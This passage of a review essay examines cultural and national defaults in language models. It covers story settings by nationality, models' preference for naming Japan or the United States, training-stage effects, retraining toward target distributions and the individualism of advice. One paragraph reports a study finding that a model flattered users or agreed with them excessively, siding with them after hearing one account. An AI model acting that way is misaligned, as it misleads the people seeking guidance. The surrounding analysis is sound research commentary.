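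The best-known conclusion is that stories for non-Western children put far more emphasis on heritage, tradition and family, but the published figures support this only indirectly. The researchers correlated each word's presence in a story with the parent's background. For African nationalities, the six most distinctive words included "vast", "desert" and "wisdom", and for Middle Eastern ones, "carpet" and "ancient". For European nationalities, they included "forest", "sparkling" and the name Luna. These words suggest a contrast between settings associated with age and wisdom and magical ones, but neither "family" nor "tradition" is in the top six for any region.

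The evidence about heritage is clearer for ethnicity and religion. "Ancestor" correlated with stories for African American parents (0.43), and "family" correlated with stories for Jewish parents (0.37). "Heritage" was a typical attribute of both African American heroes (0.38) and Jewish heroes (0.48). Most African Americans and many Jewish families live in Western countries, so the pattern also seems to apply to minorities within the West. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in descriptions of marked groups.

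The nationality named in the prompt had a large effect on landscape. Mountains were the setting for 99% of Tajik stories, and deserts for 61% of Egyptian ones. But Western and non-Western countries didn't always differ. Among German stories, 82% were set in forests or other green places and 78% in villages. For Nigerian stories, the figures were 87% and 82%.

The figures for the United States, Britain and Italy are unreliable. The percentages for the other 25 countries fit a total of 135 stories each, but the percentages for these three fit 720 each. The number of extra stories matches the number that came from prompts without a nationality, so they are probably stories for groups such as Buddhist or Middle Eastern parents that ended up in the wrong rows. This would explain why 5.6% of the "British" stories take place in a desert, and might also explain why Italian stories came out as the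 most varied of any nationality.

When the prompt named a religion, the stories usually included religious vocabulary. "Allah" correlated at 0.86 with stories for Muslim parents, followed by "faith" and "peace". Stories for Buddhist parents featured compassion and lotuses, and those for atheist parents featured the universe and wonder. Words like "compassion" are closer to a story's moral than to a religious marker, so naming a religion probably changed what some stories were about. The paper's breakdown of settings adds little evidence, because the rows for Christian, Hindu and Muslim parents are identical to those for parents, fathers and mothers.

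Social class was harder to study because most stories gave no sign of it. Depending on the nationality named, 61% to 97% of stories didn't indicate wealth or poverty. Wealthy characters were most common in stories for Iran and Egypt, appearing in about 16%, often because the hero was a prince. Poor characters were most common in stories for the Philippines, at 13%.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes social class in its prompts. In a typical prompt, a parent introduces herself as an Egyptian mother from a working-class family that follows the Muslim tradition. The prompts combine 27 nationalities with six religions, two classes, three parental roles and three descriptions of the child. Three small open models each wrote five stories for every combination in each of eight languages, 349,920 stories in total.

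Words like "market" and "diligent" appeared in more of the stories for working-class families, and words like "creative" and "garden" appeared in more of the stories for wealthy families. The model thus varied both the hero's qualities and the setting. These examples come from Qwen3-8B, and the paper doesn't report how much more common the words were.

The dataset pairs every nationality with every religion, so it could show whether the emphasis on tradition comes from being Nigerian, for example, or from being Muslim. Ouyang and colleagues haven't yet tested this. They focus on gender and language, and don't report whether non-Western nationalities get more stories about family or tradition. Their results do show that patterns in English may not hold in other languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences between stories for boys and girls in English had little in common with those in several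 other languages, while Qwen3-8B was more consistent. The Swahili results are weak because only 49% of the stories were recognizably in Swahili.

### Foreign characters in subordinate roles

Naming a nationality for one character can also affect the others. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 500,000 very short stories that an earlier team had collected from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Every prompt included an American character. Half of the prompts gave the characters unequal roles, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need", which leaves the patient's nationality open.

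A fine-tuned model identified which character each mention of a country referred to. In stories with unequal roles, the subordinate character had a foreign nationality 8,919 times and the dominant character 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Much of this gap came from the prompts, which made the dominant character American. That character could only be foreign in a partial sense, like the woman in one story who learned to make ravioli from her Italian grandmother. Italy accounted for 42% of the foreign nationalities of dominant characters, and nearly all of those stories were about teaching someone to cook.

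The match between nationality and role is stronger evidence of a default, because the prompts didn't specify which nationality should have which role. Indian, Pakistani, Russian and Ukrainian characters were mostly new employees mentored by an American software developer (59% of their appearances). Characters from a group of eight countries that included Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria were a doctor's patients in 58% of their appearances. Characters from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Vietnam were usually an American nurse's patients. French, Japanese and Brazilian characters were more often friends or romantic partners.

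A foreign subordinate character appeared in about 3.6% of the 250,000 stories with unequal roles. In nearly all the rest, the second character had no stated nationality.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked whether the models favored Americans or whichever nationality the prompt named. They used the same 50 scenarios, put a person from each of 195 countries in the dominant role, and had GPT-4.1 Nano write 30 stories for each pairing of country and scenario. Of the 292,500 stories, only 172 gave another character a foreign nationality. All 172 characters were subordinate, but the prompts had again reserved the dominant role for the person from the named country.

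The United States still stood out, with 21 of the 172 cases, or 1.4% of the American stories. The Netherlands was next with 6, and the average for all countries other than the United States was less than one. A story about an American helping a foreigner was therefore about 27 times as likely as the equivalent story about someone from another country. Favoring the named nationality can't explain this difference, although the difference rests on 21 stories from one small model.

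The large drop between the two experiments may have several causes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the change of model contributed little, because the American rate of 1.4% was close to the 1.8% in the older stories. But the 1.8% figure covers all 500,000 older stories, including those with no unequal roles. Among comparable stories the older rate was 3.6%, so the newer model, or the new wording "from the United States", probably reduced the rate by more than half.

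According to the paper's abstract, US-centric biases persist when other nationalities replace the American one. That fits poorly with the near disappearance of foreign subordinate characters, whose stories the paper's own discussion describes as vanishing. The stories still differed in atmosphere. Nguyen and colleagues compared phrases in stories for members of the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc of mostly developing countries, with phrases in stories for other countries. "Bustling market" and "mango tree" were distinctive of the first group, and "final exam" and "coffee breaks" of the second. In one story set in Kabul, an insurance salesman has to explain a concept that is foreign to the marketplace. Because the scenarios were identical, naming different countries must have caused these differences.

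### How deep the changes go

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tendency unrelated to nationality changes when the prompt names a different country. It uses 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts said that the family descended from "a rich culture" in one of 35 countries and that the story was for a daughter or a son.

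Stories for sons used more words about ability and action, and stories for daughters used more words about care and relationships. On average, the country named in the prompt changed the size of these differences but not their direction, which was the same for all 35 countries. Words about action were 16% more common for sons than for daughters when the prompt named Iran, but only 0.4% more common when it named the Philippines. Words about relationships were 13% less common for sons in stories for Japan and 1.6% less common in those for India. Some individual models reversed the pattern for some countries.

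This study also relies on word counts. When people compared 50 pairs of the stories, their judgments correlated fairly well with the counts for relationships (0.67) but poorly for action (0.25).

Based on these studies, the models probably reuse much of a story's structure from one country to the next. But "templated" is too strong a description, because the nationality in the prompt also changed some plots, introducing an occupied Palestinian village in one case and an American who rescues a foreign patient in another. The forest spirits in Norway also depended on the nationality. Religion and class changed the hero's virtues. Naming a nationality seems to bring in whatever the training data most often associates with that country, which for some countries includes a conflict or a role as well as food and scenery.

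This also means that a change beneath the markers isn't necessarily an improvement. If a model gives Guatemala a different plot from France, but always the one about a sick child and an American doctor, it has gone beyond templated localization without becoming more accurate. Neither the classifier nor the four-word sequences could distinguish that kind of change from an improvement.

Readers who know a culture could judge how often a model makes heritage the theme of its stories. *TALES* (2025) describes a large evaluation by such readers, in which 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages in India judged stories by six models in English and 13 Indian languages. But its prompts supply much of the theme, for instance by requesting a story about a teenager who feels cut off from their cultural roots. To measure the model's own choice of theme, readers would have to judge stories from prompts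 that name the place and leave the theme open.

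## April 2026: which countries models choose as examples, and where in training the preference arises

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) asked models about culture without naming a place. The answers therefore show which country a model picks, unlike stories about a named nationality. A typical prompt asked what values shape family life "in region/place", then told the model to be brief and to choose the place itself. Because of this instruction, even a model that would normally have answered in general terms had to name a place.

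Their dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), has 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 subjects ranging from sacred texts and traditional dances to commodity markets. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed repetitions and accidental place names. They then translated the set into 23 other languages, including Chinese, Hausa, Assamese and Basque. Eight models answered every question once in every language, which gave 31,680 answers per model. GPT-4o mini listed up to five places from each answer. The researchers checked 264 of its outputs by hand, in four languages, and found 98% correct.

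In most answers the model picked a country where the prompt's language is official. The share ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Command R's figure is low partly because 15% of its answers named no identifiable place. The share also varied by language, from 31% in English and 36% in Russian to 83% in Assamese. Language evidently has a large effect when a model must choose a place and the prompt gives no other cue, although Veselovsky and colleagues had found it to be a much weaker cue than a named country.

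### Japan and the United States

When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues excluded countries where the prompt's language is official, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini named both equally often.

| Model | Countries of the prompt's language | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
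| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

This way of counting favors Japan. The study treats English as an official language of the United States, so it excludes 2,028 mentions of the United States in English but counts 2,893 mentions of Japan. For prompts in Japanese, it excludes mentions of Japan and counts mentions of the United States, but there are only 736 of these. The difference between the 2,893 and the 736 is 2,157 mentions, more than half of Japan's overall lead of 3,743.

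The rule explains only part of Japan's lead. In English, Japan was ahead by 2,893 mentions to 2,028 even when American mentions were counted. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan had 10,368 mentions and the United States had 8,782. But each country led in eleven of those languages, and Chinese and Russian accounted for 1,370 of the 1,586 mentions in Japan's lead. Calling the two countries joint favorites, with Japan ahead in English, is more accurate than calling Japan a universal obsession.

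Rankings also varied with the subject of the question. The United States led on geography and on the economy, while Japan fell to third on politics and fourth on history. South Korea, which the models rarely mentioned otherwise, came third on media and entertainment. Many of the questions ask about topics such as legends, crafts and rituals, and models may choose Japan more readily when giving a vivid example of a distinctive tradition than when choosing where a nurse works.

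*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a country" and "Name a tree", eight times each, and allowed one word in reply. The models named the United States in only two of 820 answers to the country prompt, and often said Japan, France or Canada. In an older survey of American students, 66% named their own country first. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model changed its answer to a subjective question after the user added "I am from" and a country. If a model already answered as though the user were American, adding the United States should change few answers. Adding the United States never changed the fewest answers, although the estimates for individual countries were imprecise.

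These results contrast with the survey evidence, in which models answered much like people in rich Western democracies. A model can give survey answers close to a Dutch person's and still choose Kyoto as an example. The developer's home country also explains little. Qwen and DeepSeek are Chinese models, but both named Japan most often. Similarly, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with survey respondents from three countries and found that no model was most accurate for its own country's population.

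### Normalized entropy

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used two numbers to describe the spread of a model's choices. Diversity is the number of different countries it named. Normalized entropy measures how evenly it named them:

*E* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *k*,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of mentions that went to country *i* and *k* is the number of countries named. The score is 1 if every country gets an equal share and approaches 0 as one country takes everything. Suppose a model names four countries. If each gets 25% of the mentions, *E* is 1. If Japan gets 70% and the others 10% each, *E* is 0.68.

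Because the score divides entropy by log *k*, a model can lower its score by naming more countries. A model that splits its answers equally between Japan and the United States scores 1. Another that gives each of them 40% and four more countries 5% each scores 0.74, though most people would call its answers more varied. Raising *k* to the power *E* avoids this problem by giving the number of countries that would produce the same entropy if the model named them all equally often, which is 2 for the first model and 3.8 for the second. The tables below include this "effective number", calculated from the published scores.

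### Base models and tuned models

The eight models in the main test were finished chatbots. To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to eight other models, testing both the base model and the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Countries named, base → tuned | Normalized entropy | Effective number | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
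|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 39 → 30 | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 43 → 29 | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 24 → 33 | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 29 → 40 | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 39 → 24 | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 |
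| Qwen2.5 7B | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 35 → 22 | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 25 → 18 | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 27 → 18 | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 |

After tuning, models usually name more countries but concentrate more of their answers on a few. The two larger Qwen models were exceptions and named fewer countries. The paper says that entropy fell for all the models, but it rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B. Measured by the effective number of countries, both Gemma models became more varied.

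The most consistent change after tuning was in mentions of Japan, which increased in all eight models, from an average of 148 to 341. The average for the United States rose only from 299 to 343, and four models named it less often. Average mentions of China rose from 70 to 97, although the paper describes a decline. The rise came from the tuned Qwen models, which named China far more often than their base versions did (310 times against 32 for the smallest). This sign of the developer's origin appeared only after tuning.

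The base and tuned models received different prompts, which seriously confounds the comparison. To get usable answers from a base model, the researchers first showed it four sample questions with answers. Two of the sample answers began "I'll choose" and named a country the researchers had picked. If the model repeated one of those countries, they counted the answer as missing. This could hide a base model's favorite country, and the samples could also bias its answers toward similar countries. The base models averaged 243 unusable answers out of 1,320, compared with 13 for the tuned models, so the base models had fewer chances to name a rare country.

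As a check, the researchers gave three tuned OLMo models the prompt used for the base models. Japan, the United States and India remained prominent, so the prompt's wording can't account for the whole preference, though the two smaller models' choices changed more than the large model's. The researchers charted the countries for this test but did not report entropy, so we don't know how much the prompt affected the entropy comparison.

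### The shift at supervised fine-tuning

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues could test them after supervised fine-tuning, before the later stages of training. Each cell below gives normalized entropy, followed by mentions of Japan and the United States.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
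| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 (64, 97) | 0.63 (130, 520) | 0.64 (163, 566) |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 (61, 216) | 0.65 (361, 390) | 0.71 (221, 368) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 (35, 186) | 0.66 (395, 212) | 0.64 (478, 171) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 (35, 186) | 0.66 (453, 213) | 0.68 (386, 289) |

Entropy fell most during supervised fine-tuning in every row. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the effective number of countries fell from about 49 to 24. Later training changed entropy less, and for OLMo-2-32B it reversed half of the fall. The final version of OLMo-2-32B has an effective number of 37 countries, compared with 31 for the base version.

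The four rows are not independent, because both Olmo-3 models come from one base model. The developers also trained the ordinary version on top of the fine-tuned Think version (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The prompt changes at this step too, so the confound fully affects it.

The example answers used in fine-tuning are a likely influence on which countries a model names, but they can't be the only one. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the two sizes of OLMo-2 were fine-tuned on nearly the same collection of existing instruction sets and synthetic examples. Yet the smaller model named the United States four times as often as Japan, while the larger one named them almost equally often. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not search the collections for mentions of either country.

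### The case for pretraining data

The opposing view is that a model's defaults come from the text it is pretrained on, and that later training only exposes them. Some of the support comes from the CROQ study itself. Across the 24 languages, models tended to name more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (a rank correlation of 0.84). They named an average of 157 countries in English, which makes up 45% of the archive, and 41 in Assamese, which makes up 0.0025%.

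This correlation shows that web text has some influence, but it does little to explain the preference for Japan. Models answer 83% of Assamese questions with India or another country where the language is spoken, which leaves few answers that could name anywhere else, so the correlation partly reflects the influence of the prompt's language. The amount of text in a country's language also doesn't predict how often models name that country. German has a larger share of the archive than Japanese, but the models named Japan about six times as often as Germany once own-language answers were removed. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) found that models answer cultural questions more accurately when the facts appear in English Wikipedia, but cautions that those questions may be easier.

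Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the idea by controlling a model's fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. The model then wrote metaphors about five topics, including time and doubt. For most topics it clearly favored one metaphor, such as time as a river, which it could not have copied from the fine-tuning examples.

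Next they added one metaphor for each topic to the training set. When the added metaphor was the model's existing favorite, it rose to between 48% and 92% of outputs. The model did not pick up an implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. However, in their own follow-up, five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor were enough to teach it, which weakens the claim that fine-tuning cannot introduce a preference. Real fine-tuning sets hold millions of examples and could easily repeat a theme that often.

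They also found that a base model's metaphors became more alike when the prompt included sample metaphors. If sample answers also make choices of country more alike, the prompt in the CROQ study made the base models look less varied than they are, and fine-tuning would reduce variety more than the study measured. But in another test, samples about nature shifted the metaphors toward nature, so the effect depends on which samples the researchers choose.

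Parikh's census suggests that both pretraining and fine-tuning contribute to the preference. In the OLMo and Tülu models he tested at each stage, supervised fine-tuning shifted answers the most toward those that most models give. Because base models can't follow instructions, he compared the probabilities they assigned to answers instead of sampling from them. Given about six common answers per category, the base models already ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share, but it increased the most popular answer's probability in the largest model. Word frequency was a poor predictor of the most popular answer. Of the answers models gave, the most popular was also the most common in text in only 14 of 96 categories.

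The OLMo counts for Japan only partly fit this account. The OLMo-3 base model named Japan 35 times and the United States 186 times, so fine-tuning amplified an existing tendency to name Japan. But it raised Japan's count more than tenfold while the count for the United States barely changed. Something in the later training must have favored Japan over the United States, which the base model seemed more likely to name, unless the sample answers in the base model's prompt distorted its counts.

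### Other preferences, other stages

Some preferences arise mainly after supervised fine-tuning. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, compared the brands that models name with those they recommend. Models usually name Nike when asked to name a running shoe, but they recommend Brooks. In three series of open models, fine-tuning mostly had little effect on how often models chose the recommended brand. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, raised that brand's share by 11 to 24 percentage points. One DPO collection of 260,000 answer pairs contained only three preferred answers that named the brand, so the models can't have learned the choice from direct examples. Parikh suspects that the models judging the pairs passed on a general taste, but offers only partial evidence.

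This is relevant to the CROQ results because the CROQ prompt asks the model to choose rather than name, which invites a judgment. When asked to choose a sauce, one OLMo model said pesto 5% of the time as a base model, 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after DPO.

The content of the training data seems to matter more than the training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how similar the answers of Olmo 3 models were on 15 tasks. The Think version, which learned from the outputs of two other models, lost 62% of its variety at fine-tuning and 4% at DPO. The ordinary version, which learned from more varied sources, lost 38% at fine-tuning and 23% at DPO. A third group, which skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers, kept 93%. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness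 Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a preference for harmless options appeared at DPO in one OLMo series but never appeared in a Think series that had been through the same stages.

The evidence suggests that pretraining supplies the candidate countries and later training makes a few of them dominant, usually during fine-tuning in the models tested so far. Nobody has yet shown which training examples lead models to choose Japan.

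### Retraining toward a chosen distribution

If training creates a default, more training might change it. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tried this with gender, race and emotional tone in descriptions of workers. Unlike steering at the time of use, their method changes the model's weights. It works as follows:

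1. The researchers choose a target for each occupation, either official labor statistics or an even split.
2. They assign a code to every value, such as one for "male" and one for "female", and train the model to begin its answer with a code.
3. One part of the training adjusts the codes' probabilities to match the target.
4. Another part teaches the model to write an answer that fits the code.
5. When someone uses the model, the software draws a code at random according to the learned probabilities, and the model continues from there.

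The third step minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*\*(*a*) log [*P*\*(*a*) / *P*(*a*)],

where *P*\*(*a*) is the target share for value *a* and *P*(*a*) is the model's probability for its code. If the target is an even split and the model gives "male" 90%, *D* is 0.51. At 60% it is 0.02, and at 50% it is zero. Ordinary preference training has no such target, since it rewards the better answer in each pair without regard to the overall mix.

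Jiang and colleagues tested four small Qwen and Llama models with 100 prompts per occupation. They measured the average gap between target and actual shares. The table shows the gap from an even split before and after retraining. The gender columns use British occupations, and the tone column uses American ones.

| Model | Gender, direct question | Gender, story | Tone, story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.05 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
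| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.32 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.33 → 0.19 |

The method worked well on direct questions such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" Plain fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions did nearly as well, and slightly better for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the model the desired percentages in the prompt usually didn't help. DPO made the results worse. Its gap from every 50/50 gender target was 0.50, which means the model gave the same gender every time it was asked about a given occupation.

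The story results count against the method, because the retrained models were as far from an even gender split as before when asked for a day in the life of a worker. A gap of 0.34 from an even split means that 84% of the characters in an occupation have the same gender. The paper doesn't make clear whether the models in this test had also been trained on stories. If they hadn't, the change failed to carry over from questions to stories. If they had, the training failed even on the kind of prompt it used.

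Retraining did change the tone of stories, possibly because the tone prompt asked for "a specific emotional tone", while the gender prompt didn't ask for a gender. Retraining therefore failed in the case that matters most for defaults, where the prompt doesn't ask for the attribute. Jiang and colleagues instead propose that a model's existing associations are harder to override in longer texts. An experiment that asked for a gender in half of the stories could distinguish between these explanations.

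The change carried over to new occupations. Models retrained on British occupations and tested on a substantially different American list had gaps of 0.05 to 0.13 from an even split, compared with 0.27 to 0.36 for models without the retraining. However, the caption of the results table calls the test set British. The generalization is modest, because the questions had the same form as in training. The retraining hardly changed scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

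*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a model changes its advice because of a demographic detail irrelevant to the request. Reinforcement learning made this worse, partly because the reward model, which scores answers during training, was sensitive to the same details. A new training objective that compares answers to two versions of a prompt with different demographic details reduced the problem in open-ended text and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The study also found failures in open-ended answers that multiple-choice tests had missed, much as the direct questions about nurses did not predict the results in the stories.

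## 2025 to 2026: the values in advice on family, marriage and work

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to marry the person their family has chosen may not mention their country, their religion or what would happen if they refused. Any recommendation therefore depends on assumptions about all of these. "Follow your heart" suits a person who can afford to live alone and whose parents will eventually forgive them. It also implies that in a good life, love comes before a family's plans. Advice can have defaults, as stories do, but they are harder to count because they usually go unstated.

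In 2024, *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* scored models' advice against Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The best-known later test, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), reports that in most of the ten countries it covered, three leading models gave more individualist advice than people's values there would predict. Individualist advice puts a person's own wishes first, while collectivist advice gives more weight to family and community.

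### One dilemma from prompt to score

The test used ten dilemmas. In the one about arranged marriage, the family has found an educated and financially stable match and has begun making plans. The user feels no emotional connection, but the family says that feelings grow after commitment. Like the other nine, the prompt ends with "What should I do?" Jeripity Venkata scored the answers as follows:

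1. Each dilemma had up to four versions: English with no country named, the local language with no country named, and each of these with a sentence such as "I am from India". Google Translate produced the translations.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every version once, at a temperature of zero, for a total of 840 answers.
3. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, were the judges. Knowing the user's country, they rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).
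4. Each dilemma had an "anchor" for each country, which was the country's average answer to one World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale.

The result for each answer was

gap = average of the two ratings − anchor.

Suppose the judges give scores of 4 and 5 to an answer about the arranged marriage, for an average of 4.5. India's anchor for this dilemma is 2.39, so the gap for an Indian user is +2.11. For the same answer, the gap would be +3.50 for a Nigerian user (anchor 1.00) and −0.50 for a Japanese user (anchor 5.00).

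Across all 840 answers, the average gap was +0.76. It was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models push users in collectivist societies toward Western values and treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-oriented.

### The wrong survey questions

In the example above, an American user would have a gap of +2.40, larger than the Indian user's, because the American anchor is only 2.10. The anchor doesn't measure attitudes to marriage, so these figures don't support the surprising conclusion that Americans are more traditional than Indians about marriage.

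Jeripity Venkata describes the anchor, question 45, as a measure of attitudes to divorce. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, question 45 is about greater respect for authority. In Nigeria, 90.6% of the World Values Survey's respondents called it a good thing. In Japan, 80.6% of the World Values Survey's respondents called it a bad thing. With "good" coded as 1 and "bad" as 3, the averages are 1.100 for Nigeria, 2.794 for Japan and 1.564 for the World Values Survey's American sample. If Nigeria's average becomes 1 and Japan's becomes 5, the American anchor is

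1 + 4 × (1.564 − 1.100) / (2.794 − 1.100) = 2.10,

which is exactly the published figure. The study therefore compared advice about marriage with opinions about authority. It also stretched the scale between the Nigerian and Japanese averages, although the paper says that it used the lowest and highest possible answers.

Three of the other four question numbers don't match their descriptions either. The number given as the anchor for a wife's career belongs to a question about confidence in universities, and the one for challenging a manager or doctor belongs to a question about confidence in the government. The number for duties to relatives belongs to a question about whether men make better business executives than women. Only the number for the importance of religion matches its description.

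The gaps therefore can't show how far the advice was from local values. The table lists the advice scores and the average gaps, which can be calculated from the published scores and anchors.

| User's country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.23 | – | – | +0.6 |
| Nigeria (English only) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | +1.9 |
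| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | +0.8 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | +1.2 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | +0.9 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | +0.2 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | +0.5 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | +0.7 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | −0.4 |

Chinese, Mexican and Japanese users got almost equally individualist advice, averaging 3.65, 3.69 and 3.68, but their gaps are +1.2, +0.2 and −0.4. The Japanese gap is negative because four of Japan's anchors are at the top of the scale, so no advice could score above them. The paper says the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, but by its own figures China and Russia have larger gaps than India.

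Even with better survey questions, a judge's rating of one piece of advice would still measure something different from a country's average survey answer. Nothing establishes that a 4 on one corresponds to a 4 on the other, even when both scales run from 1 to 5. It would be sounder to ask people in each country what they would advise in the same dilemma and have the same judges rate their answers.

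### What remains of the individualism finding

The advice scores don't depend on the anchors. English prompts that named no country produced clearly individualist advice. The study ran these prompts only as the American baseline, with 30 answers, but the Nigerian prompts without a country used the same English text and scored almost the same (4.17 against 4.23). The similar scores also suggest that telling the judges a different country had little effect on their ratings here.

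Naming a country in an English prompt lowered the average to 3.71. India's score fell furthest, to about the midpoint of the scale, while Germany's was higher than the American baseline. The advice for every country except India stayed on the individualist side. The models thus adapted most to India, one of the two countries that Jeripity Venkata identifies as having the worst mismatch.

Some differences between topics also remain. Adding the average anchors back to the published gaps gives scores of about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage, 3.2 for choosing between a religious event and a career opportunity, and 3.1 for challenging a manager. So the models backed the individual more firmly on family questions than on work questions. The further claim that the models are more deferential at work than local people is unsupported, because its anchor was confidence in the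 government.

The two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.575, which means they shared about a third of their variation, and no human checked them. Each model answered each version only once, so the study didn't measure how much a model's advice varies when the same question is repeated. The models differed little in how they responded to language. Adding the local language to a named country lowered Claude's score by 0.14 and raised Gemini's by 0.14, and neither change was quite statistically significant after correcting for testing three models.

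The dilemmas also have a confound, because most of them set the user's wish against the family's. For example, the user hates the degree, doesn't love the match or wants to keep the job. A model that tends to side with the user would score as individualist on these prompts, whatever its values on family. Models do have this tendency. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found excessive agreement or praise in 25% of conversations about relationships, against 9% of guidance conversations overall. A common form was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Researchers could separate the two explanations by reversing the dilemma, so that the user wants to accept the match and friends call it old-fashioned.

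### A larger test with real questions

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) used 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family posted on an English-language advice forum. Eight models answered them in English, in each of twelve other languages, and in English while playing a native speaker of one of those languages. In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing, and "redirection", which covers less direct approaches such as mediation or compromise.

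The models chose confrontation for 34.1% of the questions in English, 32.3% when playing a native speaker of another language in English, and 28.8% in the other languages. Redirection rose from 52.0% in English to 57.6% in the other languages. The change went in the same direction in most languages, and it held when Won and Hu kept only the best translations. A model playing a Korean speaker in English therefore gives advice closer to its ordinary English advice than to the advice it would give in Korean.

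The apparent conflict with the individualism audit, where naming a country had a larger effect than changing the language, may come from differences in what was tested. "I am from Korea" describes the user, while a native-speaker persona describes the adviser. The outcomes also differ, because confronting a relative is not necessarily individualistic and a person can do it for the family's sake as well as their own.

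In the longer answers, GPT-4o rated the persona's advice as less concrete, less attentive to other people's feelings and less useful for planning what to do, even though it contained more friendly, positive words. Ratings by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, mostly differed in the same direction. As in the audit, no speakers of the languages rated the advice, so the study doesn't show which version they would prefer. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), teachers, counselors and other people who give advice at work compared AI answers with Reddit's without knowing the source. They assessed the quality of the advice but not whether it fit a culture.

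### Assumptions from a name

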